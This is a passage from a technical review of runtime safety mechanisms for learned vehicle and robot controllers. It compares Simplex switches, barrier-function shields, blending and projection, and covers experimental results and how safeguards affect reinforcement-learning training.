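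A blend can also be provably safe without a separate guard, but the backup controller's weight s must reach 1 when the safety margin h, calculated for that controller, reaches zero. The backup controller then has full control at the edge of the safe set. Far inside the set, s is close to 0. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes such a scheme, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses one for an F-16 test jet.

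For instance, s = e^(−h/5), with h in metres, has this shape. If the learned driver in the braking example requests +1 m/s² at 20 m/s, the car receives about 0 m/s² at a margin of 10 m, −3.5 m/s² at a margin of 2.2 m (a gap of 35.5 m) and −6 m/s² at the edge. With the obstacle in the middle of the road, the blend might still steer straight at first. As the car runs out of room to pass on the right, the backup controller's weight rises and it completes its swerve. The car avoids the obstacle, but it swerves more sharply than either controller originally planned because it lost time following a compromise that neither had proposed.

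Blending needs less computing than a barrier-function filter that solves an optimisation problem in every cycle. However, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* notes that, unlike the filter, blending cannot balance the two commands optimally. Jäger and colleagues add that conflicting commands may cancel each other out and hold the vehicle in a state that neither controller intended. They also expect that a blending weight that is safe everywhere will bring in the backup controller earlier than necessary. For these reasons, they consider blends hard to certify.

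### A weighted Simplex on a model car

Researchers at Vanderbilt University tested blending on DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale model car with a camera and a small on-board computer. *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots* (Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues) describes the original study, and *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) gives a longer account. The learned driver, a neural network, computes a steering angle from the camera image and the speed. The backup controller finds the edges of the track with conventional image processing. If it sees both edges, it steers straight ahead; if it sees only one, it steers 30° to the appropriate side; and if it sees neither, it stops the car.

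A Simplex architecture usually requires a backup controller that has been proven safe, but nobody proved this one safe, and it often was not. It identified the type of track segment correctly in 89.6% of 3,000 images and became unreliable above 0.35 m/s. In curves at 0.65 m/s, it left the track 10 times in 10 laps, while the network left it 8 times. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore hoped that a mixture of the two would do better than either alone.

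The weights on the network and the backup controller were set in two ways. In the fixed version, the car follows the network unless the two controllers disagree by more than a threshold. The car then slows down, and the steering command becomes 80% network and 20% backup. In the context-sensitive version, a reinforcement learning program chooses both the weights and the speed. Its reward is higher the faster the car goes and the closer it stays to the middle of the track, with a large penalty if the car leaves the track. After training, the program gave the backup controller a weight of 0.05 on straights, 0.15 near curves and 0.2 in curves.

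The fixed version left the track 40% less often than the network alone, and the context-sensitive version 60% less often. Ramakrishna and colleagues also report a higher speed, about 0.4 m/s. The extra computation lengthened the control cycle from 80 to 130 milliseconds.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from blending. Both blended versions also adjusted the car's speed, which would have helped in curves even without a second steering command. The network and the backup controller each drove 10 laps at every constant speed, whereas the blended versions varied their speed, and the researchers grouped those versions' errors by speed afterwards. A version that rarely drove at 0.65 m/s had few chances to leave the track at that speed. The published comparison of errors does not include an ordinary Simplex switch, and the researchers did not measure jerk, although they had proposed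 blending partly to avoid abrupt transitions.

This blend offers no guarantee, because the backup controller's weight is only a fifth even in a curve. If the network steers straight ahead while the backup controller outputs 30°, the wheels turn by 6°. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate occasional violations of their limits. Occasionally leaving a tarpaulin track is tolerable in a way that hitting a pedestrian is not.

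### Transients under a shield

Shields can avoid the jump in the command if they act early. Under the 10% rule for barrier functions, the braking in the example built up with a jerk of at most 6 m/s³. But this shield first intervenes at a gap of 56.7 m, while a switch with a jerk limit of 10 m/s³ can act as late as 43.8 m. A projection that only requires the next state to be safe is almost as abrupt as an unlimited switch, with a jerk of up to 65 m/s³. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists projection among the methods that can correct a command abruptly. The paper's own method learns how sharply to blend in a safe command.

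A shield based on an explicit barrier function has no waiting controller whose integrator could drift. A replacement shield that calls a failsafe controller can have the same mismatch as a Simplex switch. Delays affect both designs equally. If the brakes cannot increase deceleration faster than 10 m/s³, a shield needs the same larger safe set as a switch, however small its corrections are.

During a lane change, a shield that slightly adjusts the steering or speed lets the learned driver finish the manoeuvre, but one that forbids the lane change halfway through leaves the car straddling two lanes, as a switch might. To prevent this, the shield has to treat an unfinished lane change as a separate state and check, before the car starts one, that the car will continue to have a safe way to complete or abandon it.

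Projection always selects a command from the safe set, so it never produces the unsafe average that blending can. Its output can still jump when the safe set has two separate parts. With the obstacle in the middle of the road, a learned driver that aims 10 cm left of the obstacle's centre is given a path 1.75 m to the left. If its aim drifts to 10 cm right of the centre, the nearest safe path is 1.75 m to the right. To prevent this jump, the shield has to keep to one side even when the other becomes slightly closer to the learned driver's command.

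## What driving experiments measured

Driving experiments can measure how often the car collides, how much of the time the backup controller drives, and how much slower or less successful the journey becomes. A low collision count means little by itself, because the car may never collide if the backup controller always drives.

### Switches with learned drivers

In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) used simulation to test Simplex-Drive, a Simplex switch for lane changes in dense traffic. A network trained by reinforcement learning normally drives, and a verified component decides when to hand over to a backup controller that uses velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision with another road user moving at its current velocity. If another car is 30 m ahead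 in the same lane, travelling at 12 m/s, any speed above 18 m/s would close the gap within five seconds, so a backup controller that looks five seconds ahead has to choose a lower speed or change lanes.

Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and report that it always kept the car safe without sacrificing control performance, even when the network's choices led away from safe states. How well these results hold on real roads depends on how other drivers behave. If a neighbouring car suddenly swerves, the velocity obstacle is out of date, and the backup controller has to respond in time.

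In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested a switch with four learned drivers on a one-tenth-scale racing car, first in simulation and then on a real track. Two drivers had learned to imitate a conventional controller that kept to the middle of the track, one using camera images and the other using nine laser distance readings. The other two had learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded progress around the track. All four only steered, while a separate controller held the speed constant.

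Twenty times a second, the monitor calculates a reach tube for the next second, assuming that the car keeps its current steering command. If the tube touches a wall or an obstacle, a backup controller that steers towards gaps takes over. The learned driver regains control only after its commands have passed the same test for 1.25 s. The monitor never checks whether the backup controller could recover from the predicted state, and nobody had verified this backup controller or the one on DeepNNCar. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore enter a state where a collision is inevitable.

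The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs (6.5%), each lasting up to a minute. In 53 of those collisions, a controller trained by imitation was driving at 1.5 m/s, the highest speed tested. Musau and colleagues had chosen the one-second horizon partly because the car could stop within that time, but the simulator modelled friction differently and required a longer horizon. Extending the horizon eliminated these collisions in later runs. The switch was active in all the runs counted, so the results do not show how many collisions it prevented. The researchers count the other 93.5% of runs as successes in preventing unsafe behaviour, but some of them might have been safe without the switch.

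The following table shows the average share of time each learned driver was in control during simulated runs with six traffic cones at random positions on the track.

| Learned driver | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, imitation | 78% | 54% | 38% |
| Laser network, imitation | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Laser network, reinforcement learning | 43% | 13% | 9% |
| Linear controller, reinforcement learning | 67% | 46% | 27% |

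The two laser networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. With the same switch, on the track without cones at 1.0 m/s, the speed assumed in training, the imitation network was in control 95% of the time and the reinforcement-learning network 11%. The reinforcement-learning network took bends aggressively, so the monitor kept rejecting its steering.

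Musau and colleagues completed 80 runs on the real track at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, with no obstacles on the track, and had no collisions. But the learned controllers drove only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and the settings, so the lack of collisions is largely due to the backup controller.

One reason was that the networks transferred poorly from simulation to reality. Another was that the real track was mostly less than a metre wide, while the simulated one was at least two. The monitor's assumption of constant steering is especially restrictive on a narrow track. The car measures 0.45 m between its axles and can turn its wheels by up to 34°. In the researchers' model, holding that angle for a second at 1 m/s would turn the car through 86°, usually into a wall. A learned driver that steers sharply for a fraction of a second to get round a bend will therefore fail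 the monitor's test, even though its steering is correct.

The hardware tests also showed that the monitor could run on a small on-board computer, where it took 5 to 11 milliseconds on average. It missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines in every configuration, and at most 0.07% when the limit was 25 milliseconds instead of 10. The learned drivers ran on a separate computer because the camera network would have used too much of the car's processing power.

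### How much the backup controller drives

The racetrack study with proofs on demand had a much lower intervention rate. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) reported the 123 to 268 interventions described earlier over 15,000 control cycles, or 7.5 laps. That is fewer than two per hundred cycles, even though the switch started without a precomputed safe set.

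The task was easier in several ways. The main controller was a conventional program that steered towards a series of points along the track, rather than a learned driver. The simulated car was a point that could change speed instantly, and its heading could take only 36 values. The proofs covered this simplified car, so the experiment measured how often the switch interferes when its model is exact. It did not test whether the guarantee would hold on a real car.

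The 2025 study also let the software extend the backup controller. In this version, the backup controller started with a single instruction to stop, which applied only when the car was near the centre line and pointing along the track. When the main controller was about to enter a state that this instruction did not cover, the software searched for a short manoeuvre that would return the car to a covered state. It tried combinations of two headings and durations, which are enough for most U-shaped and S-shaped turns, and added a manoeuvre only after proving it safe. With these additions, the switch allowed the main controller to enter more states.

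The repairs saved engineers from designing a complete backup controller but took far more computation. Simulating ten laps with repairs took 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 on Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend making the repairs in a simulator before deployment. The number of repairs fell sharply after the first few laps because the main controller kept returning to similar states.

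With a long dwell time, even a rare intervention can leave the backup controller driving well after the problem has ended. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a switch for a path-following controller trained by reinforcement learning, with a final test on a wheeled Husky robot. The switch kept the robot within 0.9 m of its path. On one path the backup controller never had to intervene, so the average speed, 0.543 m/s, was almost the same as without the switch. On a square path it did have to intervene, and the design required a dwell time of 12.45 s, in which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels about six metres.

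The study concludes that the switch made an imperfect learned controller safe to use but lowered its average speed. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) likewise reports that pairing a learned controller with a backup safety controller can significantly reduce performance. These results don't show that every switch must slow the vehicle. A larger safe set would let the learned controller drive longer, and a shorter dwell time would limit the performance lost in each intervention.

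### A switch that never fired

A safeguard can also affect driving without taking control. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several safeguards on LMDrive, a vision-language-action driver that receives images, laser measurements and written instructions and outputs points for the car to follow. They used the simulator CARLA, with 16 routes in eight towns. Four routes were at night, five in rain, three in dense fog and four on clear days. They repeated each configuration five times.

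The main measure in the driving experiments was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route the car completes by a penalty factor for infractions. A car that completes half of a route with a penalty factor of 0.8 scores 40. The infraction score is the penalty factor alone, and a value of 1 means the car committed no infractions.

The study mainly aimed to improve the written input to the driver, LMDrive. LMDrive normally receives separate phrases, such as an instruction to turn left and a warning about pedestrians. Li and colleagues replaced these with text that gives distances and speeds and explains how a hazard affects the manoeuvre. For example, the text might say that the car should turn left but first yield to a pedestrian five metres away. This information came from the simulator, so LMDrive did not have to detect the pedestrian itself.

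One safeguard was a Simplex switch that would fire if the learned driver's planned path did not turn at least 20° in the instructed direction before a junction, or if the car did not move within about 1.5 s of the driver pressing the accelerator. CARLA's built-in traffic controller, which has access to the map and the true positions of other road users, would then drive for at least one second. The software around the switch also limited steering to 80% of its maximum and throttle to 90%, even while the learned driver was in control.

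Another safeguard, a braking monitor, commanded emergency braking whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed speed. The table shows the results for a version of LMDrive that the researchers had fine-tuned on ranked driving decisions. The fine-tuning itself made almost no difference to the driving score.

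| Configuration | Driving score, with 95% interval | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 32.49 ± 3.34 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| With braking monitor | 22.02 ± 4.07 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| With switch and limits | 33.17 ± 1.42 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| With better text | 40.45 ± 3.79 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| With better text, switch and limits | 35.74 ± 1.37 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

The braking monitor reduced the driving score by about a third. According to Li and colleagues, it often braked unnecessarily, so the car kept stopping and restarting until the simulator ended the run because the car was blocked. The infraction score also worsened, so the car made less progress without driving more safely.

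The braking example helps to explain the false alarms. For a stationary obstacle, a two-second threshold triggers braking at a gap of 2v metres, while a car that can brake at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to stop. At 5 m/s, the monitor brakes 10 m from the obstacle, although the car needs just 2.1 m. At 30 m/s, it brakes at 60 m, although the car needs 75 m. A fixed time-to-collision threshold is therefore too cautious in slow city traffic and too late on a motorway. The repeated stopping also resembles the effect of an unlatched release. Once the car has stopped, it is no longer approaching anything, so the monitor lets the driver accelerate into the same situation again.

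The Simplex switch did no such damage, because it never fired in the 96 route runs that Li and colleagues logged, half of which used the better text. Even with the switch in place, the car committed infractions and completed less than half of each route on average. The triggers were designed to detect two particular failures, and the driver failed in other ways.

Adding the switch and its steering and throttle limits to the driver with the better text reduced its score from 40.45 to 35.74. The better text had raised the score by 7.96 points, and the safeguard removed 4.71 of them. Since the backup controller never drove, Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the limits. They argue that the driver with the original text rarely steered hard enough to reach the steering limit, whereas the driver with the better text received earlier warnings of hazards and so made sharper evasive manoeuvres,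 which the limit restricted.

For example, suppose a car has 2.7 m between its axles and can turn its wheels by up to 35°. At low speed and full steering, it moves 2.8 m sideways over five metres of travel. With steering limited to 80%, or 28°, it moves only 2.3 m, so it could hit an obstacle that it would have cleared with full steering.

The evidence for this loss is weaker than for the damage from the braking monitor. The 95% intervals around 40.45 and 35.74 overlap slightly, whereas those for the driver with and without the braking monitor do not. Li and colleagues inferred the cause from the trigger logs. They propose relaxing the limits but report no run with relaxed limits. They also tested the better text and the switch together on the fine-tuned driver only.

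The limits act as a simple projection shield. If the driver requests 95% steering, the software outputs 80%, the closest permitted value. But the permitted range is the same in every state, whereas a proper shield would allow full steering whenever it is safe, so the failure is not evidence against projection in general. It does show that a safeguard's side effects can matter more than its interventions, and that they can occur even if it never intervenes. Engineers can detect such effects by running the complete safeguard with its triggers disabled and comparing the result with the unprotected driver.

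### A barrier-function correction in a racing simulator

The limits in CARLA ignored the car's surroundings. *Safety with Agency* tests correction better, with 83 human drivers instead of a neural network. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator. The experiment compared unassisted driving, a switch that acts at the last moment, and a barrier-function filter.

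Both safeguards used a learned safety function Q(x, u), which estimates how close the car will come to leaving the track or touching another vehicle if it takes action u in state x and then drives as safely as possible. V(x), the highest value of Q over all available actions, plays the same role as in the blimp experiments. The switch applies the safest action once V reaches zero, while the filter acts earlier by limiting how quickly the safety value may fall. This works without equations for the car's motion, which the simulator does not provide.

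The filter improved safety and satisfaction over no assistance. Compared with the switch, it was at least as robust, and drivers found it more comfortable and felt more in control. These results support correction over a last-moment switch when a person is driving, but only part of this benefit would carry over to a neural network, because a network does not feel startled or lose confidence when a safeguard overrides it. The network still has to continue from wherever the intervention leaves the car, and an abrupt intervention may leave the car at a speed and position that were rare in the network's training.

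The safety function was also learned, not proven correct, so the experiment compares two ways of intervening but does not show that either guarantees safety. An error in the function would affect both designs, though perhaps not equally, because the switch's timing depends on the function only near V = 0, while the filter uses it throughout the approach.

### Both designs on the same road

A direct comparison of the two designs would test a switch and a shield with the same learned driver in the same traffic and count collisions. Tsai and Hariri (2026) came close to this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They adapted the Simplex-Drive approach to a highway simulator and also tested optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). ORCA is a form of projection because it chooses the collision-free velocity closest to the desired one, assuming that the other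 vehicles also do their share to avoid collisions.

However, Tsai and Hariri studied a different problem, in which a car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within a fuel budget. A rule-based planner issued high-level commands, and the researchers injected faults into them. A command could be safe for the next few seconds and still make the mission impossible, for example by skipping a checkpoint. Their own monitor predicts both the car's safety and its progress on the mission, and replaces a command if either prediction fails. The table shows results from 108 runs with each safeguard.

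| Safeguard | Successful missions | Runs that violated a restricted zone | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex switch | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| ORCA | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Mission monitor | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

Neither the switch nor ORCA improved the success rate, because neither had any information about checkpoints or fuel. The 95% interval for ORCA overlaps the interval for the car without a safeguard, so the lower success rate with ORCA may be due to chance. Tsai and Hariri report no collision counts that would show whether the switch or ORCA protected the car better.

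ORCA intervened 36 times as often as the switch, but it did not necessarily disturb the planner 36 times as much, because a projection shield may make dozens of small corrections where a switch makes one large one. Comparing only the number of interventions favours the switch, and comparing only their size favours the shield, so a fair comparison needs both, along with their effect on the journey.

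Tsai and Hariri repeated part of the experiment with a learned driver, a network trained by reinforcement learning on an ordinary highway task. Alone, it completed 28% of 36 missions. With the Simplex switch it completed 25%, a difference well within the margin of error, and with the mission monitor it completed 75%. The switch caused no detectable loss of performance here, but it fired only about 1.5 times per run, and the experiment was too small to show a modest loss.

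The mission monitor depended heavily on its backup controller, which follows the lane and slows down. In the main experiment, 30 runs with this monitor failed, and the backup controller had already activated in all of them. In 24 of the 30, the car also broke a basic safety limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures. The monitor had usually detected the problem, but slowing down in the lane was not enough to solve it.

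In the nearest controlled comparison outside driving, Dunlap and colleagues tested the four designs that Hobbs and colleagues describe, two switches and two optimising filters, on one simulated spacecraft docking task with speed limits. Because every design had the same task, their interventions and computing times can be compared. But the equations of motion for docking are well understood, and a docking target does not move unexpectedly as other vehicles can, so the comparison cannot show which design would cope best with traffic.

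### Why collision counts cannot rank the designs

Comparing collision rates across experiments can be misleading. Musau and colleagues tested the same switch in simulation, where its collision rate was 6.5%, and on a real track, where it was zero. The real car drove more slowly on average, without obstacles, and mostly under its backup controller. If one figure had come from a paper about a switch and the other from a paper about a shield, a reader might have attributed the difference to the designs instead of the test conditions.

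Judging a safeguard also requires the collision rate of the same driver without it. Suppose one safeguard reduces collisions from 40 to 2 per hundred runs, while another, tested with a better driver on an easier road, reduces them from 2 to 1. Comparing only the final rates would favour the second safeguard, even though it prevents half of collisions and the first prevents 95%.

If 80 independent runs produce no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. For the 127 collision-free experiments with Pek and Althoff's BMW, the corresponding limit is 2.3%, assuming that the experiments are a random sample of the situations the car will face. Researchers choose many tests because they are difficult, so neither figure predicts how often a car would crash on ordinary roads.

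The safe set can also matter more than the choice between switching and shielding. On the wet road in the braking example, a switch and a projection shield would both let the car crash if they still assumed dry-road braking. If one team models the road correctly and another does not, the difference in their collision counts reflects the road models, not the choice of design. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to test the switch and the shield with the same safe set, learned driver, sensors and reaction time, and also report results with no safeguard and with the backup controller driving throughout.

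An experiment comparing the two designs would need about 2,300 independent runs with each to distinguish between collision rates of 2% and 1%, assuming an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% significance level. Replaying the same traffic scenarios with both designs can reduce this number, because each pair of runs starts under equal conditions. But the runs diverge once a safeguard intervenes. A few seconds after braking hard, a car meets different traffic than it would have if it had slowed gently, and the simulated drivers around it have to react realistically in both cases.

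## How each design changes the learned driver

A safeguard's effect on the learned driver depends on when engineers add it. If they add it after training, the network's parameters stay the same, and the safeguard changes only which commands reach the car and which situations the car gets into next. If the safeguard is active during training, it also changes the data the network learns from. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the network's own actions produce the data.

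### What the learner sees after an override

In the braking example, the car travels at 20 m/s with a gap of 35.5 m, so any acceleration from −6 to +0.49 m/s² is safe. Suppose that on three occasions in this state the learner proposes +0.6, +1 and +2 m/s². A projection shield replaces all three with +0.49, and a Simplex switch replaces them with −6. Under either design, the three proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward, so the learner cannot learn from them that +0.6 was the closest to safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

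Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an actor network, which chooses actions, alongside a critic network, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. If a shield maps a whole range of proposed actions to one action, an accurate critic gives them all the same estimate, so training does not move the actor towards the safe set. In a quadrotor example, Markgraf and colleagues found that the actor's proposals never reached the safe set. An inaccurate critic can work better by chance, because its estimates may still vary across the range and give training a direction in which to shift the actor.

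Engineers can instead treat the safeguard as the last layer of the actor and pass the learning signal back through it. This multiplies the signal by the rate at which the executed command changes with the requested one. While a Simplex switch is overriding the learned driver, this rate is zero for both steering and acceleration. With a projection shield, it is zero only in the direction of the correction, so if the shield limits only acceleration, the learned driver can still receive a learning signal for its steering.

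The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

w‖u_L − u‖²

where u_L is the proposed command, u the executed one and w a weight. With the projection shield, the proposals of +0.6, +1 and +2 m/s² then cost about 0.01w, 0.26w and 2.28w, which gives the critic a slope towards the safe range. With the Simplex switch, the same formula charges nothing for +0.49 but 43.6w for +0.6, because the executed command is −6. The penalty also changes what the network is trying to achieve. If w is too large, the network may avoid useful manoeuvres near the edge of the safe set.

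### Switches and filters during training

Hamilton and colleagues compared switches and barrier-function filters under controlled conditions, but on pendulum and spacecraft docking tasks instead of driving. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, safeguard and training method. They then tested each agent 100 times with the safeguard on and 100 times with it off.

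In the docking tasks, the agent had to reach a target without exceeding a speed limit that fell as it approached. The table shows how often agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) docked in the two-dimensional version, first with the safeguard on and then with it off. Agents trained with the other algorithm, soft actor-critic, rarely docked.

| Safeguard | Trained without safeguard or penalty | Trained with safeguard, no penalty | Trained with safeguard and penalty |
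|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switch | 60% / 47% | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% |
| Implicit switch | 73% / 27% | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% |
| Explicit filter | 61% / 37% | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% |
| Implicit filter | 49% / 20% | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% |

The best agents were trained with the explicit Simplex switch and penalised for each intervention. With the safeguard off, they docked 89% of the time and broke the speed limit in only 1.2 steps per run, compared with about 150 for penalised agents from the other three designs. Docking rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Agents trained with the explicit switch but no penalty docked almost as often once the switch was removed, but they were speeding for about two-thirds of each run.

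Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the safeguard. Their main evidence is that success fell when they switched it off, for example from 92% to 34% for agents trained with the implicit switch. They write that only an agent trained with a safeguard can develop this dependence. But the first column of the table shows a similar drop, from 73% to 27%, for agents trained without the implicit switch. The switch evidently helped any agent that drove too fast, whether or not the agent had trained with one.

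A better test is to compare agents without the safeguard. Those trained with the implicit switch docked in 34% of runs, against 27% for those trained without a safeguard, so the switch had not made them worse. Agents trained without a safeguard but with a penalty for speeding docked in 91% of runs when tested with the implicit switch and 93% when tested without it. Much of the apparent dependence therefore came from a reward that gave the agents no reason to slow down.

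Small differences between the designs may also be due to chance. The study trained a new batch of ten unprotected, unpenalised agents for each safeguard. These batches should differ only by chance, yet their success rates without a safeguard ranged from 20% to 47%.

Hamilton and colleagues argue that the explicit switch did best because a switch waits until the last moment to intervene, which lets the agent explore more and collect more varied data. They argue that a filter corrects the agent earlier and so produces more repetitive data. The number of interventions supports the claim that switches wait longer. Agents trained with only a speeding penalty broke the limit about once per run, and the switches also intervened about once per run. The filters corrected the same kind of agent in more than 130 steps per run.

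However, the argument does not explain why the implicit switch, which also waits, produced much worse agents than the explicit one in two dimensions. In three dimensions, penalised agents trained with either switch docked on their own in over 90% of runs, and those trained with the explicit filter did so in 89%.

Speeding penalties may be another cause. Even with the explicit switch on, unpenalised agents averaged −22.5 points. Under the study's scoring, only speeding can lose an agent that many points, so the switch apparently let some speeding through. If so, a penalised agent would have lost at least 0.1 points for each speeding step, plus 0.001 points for each intervention. A stricter switch would have protected it from the larger penalty. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalties, so their results cannot show whether this was the cause.

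The same experiments also tested safeguards added only after training. In two dimensions, this barely changed the success rate of agents that had already learned to respect the speed limit, even when a filter made over a hundred corrections per run. In three dimensions, the implicit filter overrode such agents at every step and cut their success rate from 80% to 3%. Agents trained with this filter also failed, but their failure is stronger evidence about the filter than about what they learned.

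### Learning from the executed action

Another way to avoid aliasing is to record the executed action in the training data instead of the proposed one. When Hamilton and colleagues also tried this, their PPO agents almost never docked, with or without the safeguard.

Phan and colleagues found a similar problem with a pendulum balanced on a cart. When the backup controller replaced an unsafe command, they trained one set of networks on the replacement. In all 1,000 test runs, these networks eventually proposed a command from which the backup controller could not recover, on average after about 15 steps. For another set, the researchers kept the unsafe proposal in the training data with a penalty, then used the backup controller to end the run safely. These networks proposed no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The result held for two learning algorithms, and replacing unsafe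 commands with random safe ones did not help. When a network trains only on safe replacements, its training data does not show that its own proposals were bad.

A learned policy can depend heavily on its filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports on teams of simulated robots trained to reach their goals without colliding. Robots trained using soft actor-critic with a barrier-function filter collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The paper attributes this to aliasing, which leads the critic to overrate unsafe proposals, and to a gap in the training data. The filter kept the robots from getting close to a collision, so they never learned how to escape one.

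Their own method does learn from executed actions, but it fills that gap. During training, the software generates states in which robots are about to collide, uses the filter to compute a safe command for each, and trains the network to copy it, so no robot has to enter these states. Without the filter, the resulting networks had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes when each robot sensed only its surroundings. When each robot received the full scene, the collision rate reached 8.3% in the hardest setting. For robots that control their velocity directly, Gadipudi and colleagues also proved that bounding the copying error bounds how far a robot can cross its safety margin.

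Engineers could use the same method for a learned driver if they had a filter that worked well in invented traffic situations. If the driver works from camera images, they would also have to generate realistic images of near-collisions.

### A blend that the network can learn through

Cao, Lui Sha and colleagues designed AutoSafe to preserve the learning signal during an intervention. AutoSafe blends the learned and backup commands, so it shares the hazards of blending when steering around obstacles. If the backup controller has weight λ, a small change in the learned command changes the executed command by 1 − λ times as much. The learning signal therefore weakens gradually as λ rises and disappears only at λ = 1. Random exploration shrinks by the same factor, so the executed commands vary less as the car nears the edge of the safe set.

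The weight depends on the safety margin m, scaled so that it is 1 deep inside the safe set and 0 at the edge:

λ = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The higher the sharpness p, the later the backup controller steps in. At half the full margin, the backup controller's weight is 38% if p = 1, 8% if p = 5 and practically zero if p = 25. AutoSafe learns p together with the driving policy, keeping it between 1 and 25. The backup controller has full control at the edge at any p in this range.

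The table compares AutoSafe with a network trained under an ordinary Simplex switch with the same backup controller. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Simulated task | AutoSafe reward | Switch reward | AutoSafe violations | Switch violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 478 | 385 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −131 | −124 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 741 | 18 | 0 | 50 |
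| Four-legged robot | 2,015 | 1,881 | 0 | 0.2 |

AutoSafe's advantage is clearest on the quadrotor. The switch did slightly better at glucose control, and the difference on the four-legged robot is small compared with the variation between seeds. When Cao and colleagues made both designs intervene earlier on that robot, neither had any violations, and the switch earned more reward (1,970 versus 1,479).

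AutoSafe also beat a barrier-function filter by a wide margin, but the filter was a weak baseline. Its barrier functions were the distances to the limits on position, angle and similar quantities. A distance to a position limit, like the gap in the braking example, does not respond immediately to a force or an acceleration. Cao and colleagues report that the filter's optimisation problem often had no solution and that more tuning might have helped.

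In a further experiment, hard switching disrupted learning when the backup controller and the learner had different goals. The backup controller always drove the cart to the centre of its track, while the learner earned its reward either at the centre or at a point 0.1 or 0.2 m away. When the goals differed, the switch's interventions stopped becoming rarer after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors grew. With AutoSafe, the backup controller's weight kept falling. The same conflict could arise in a car if the backup controller always stops while the learned driver is rewarded for making progress.

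AutoSafe's formal guarantee comes from the hard trigger that gives the backup controller full control, as in an ordinary Simplex switch. Cao and colleagues derived the general shape of the blend by assuming that the safety margin varies linearly between the two commands, but AutoSafe's formula does not calculate the probability of a violation. The trigger also tests the current state instead of the state one cycle ahead, so a blended command can take the system outside the calculated safe set before the backup controller takes full control. With the trigger at the edge of that set, AutoSafe averaged one violation on the quadrotor and one on the four-legged robot. Moving the trigger inwards eliminated these violations but reduced the reward somewhat on the four-legged robot.

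### Retraining while the backup controller drives

In Neural Simplex, the network continues to propose commands while the backup controller drives. The software simulates one step of each proposal without executing it, and gives it a large penalty if the backup controller could not have recovered from the result. The network learns from these penalties.

In the rover experiment, each step under the backup controller provided one update to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested it at several stages, each time without the backup controller and from the same 1,000 starting points.

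| Network | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 |

Ordinary training was far less efficient than retraining. After three million more updates, 78 of the 1,000 runs still included an unrecoverable command. According to Phan and colleagues, retraining was more efficient because it concentrated on states near the switching boundary, while ordinary training started from random positions. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the network may have learned this course better than it learned to avoid obstacles in general.

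Retraining also worked in two other simulations, although Phan and colleagues had deliberately stopped the initial training early. On the pendulum, the number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 976 in 1,000 to zero after 4,477 updates. In a simulated artificial pancreas, it fell from all 1,000 to zero after 61 updates.

A shield could collect the same kind of data by simulating each command before correcting it. However, the method needs a model that predicts the result of an unsafe command. It also changes the network during service, which can affect how well the monitor works.

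### When the driver improves but the monitor does not

An ideal monitor would reject every unsafe command, so it would not matter which mistakes the learned driver makes, but a real monitor misses some of them, for example when a sensor fails to detect an obstacle. If training removes mainly the mistakes the monitor would have caught, the monitor will stop a smaller share of the rest.

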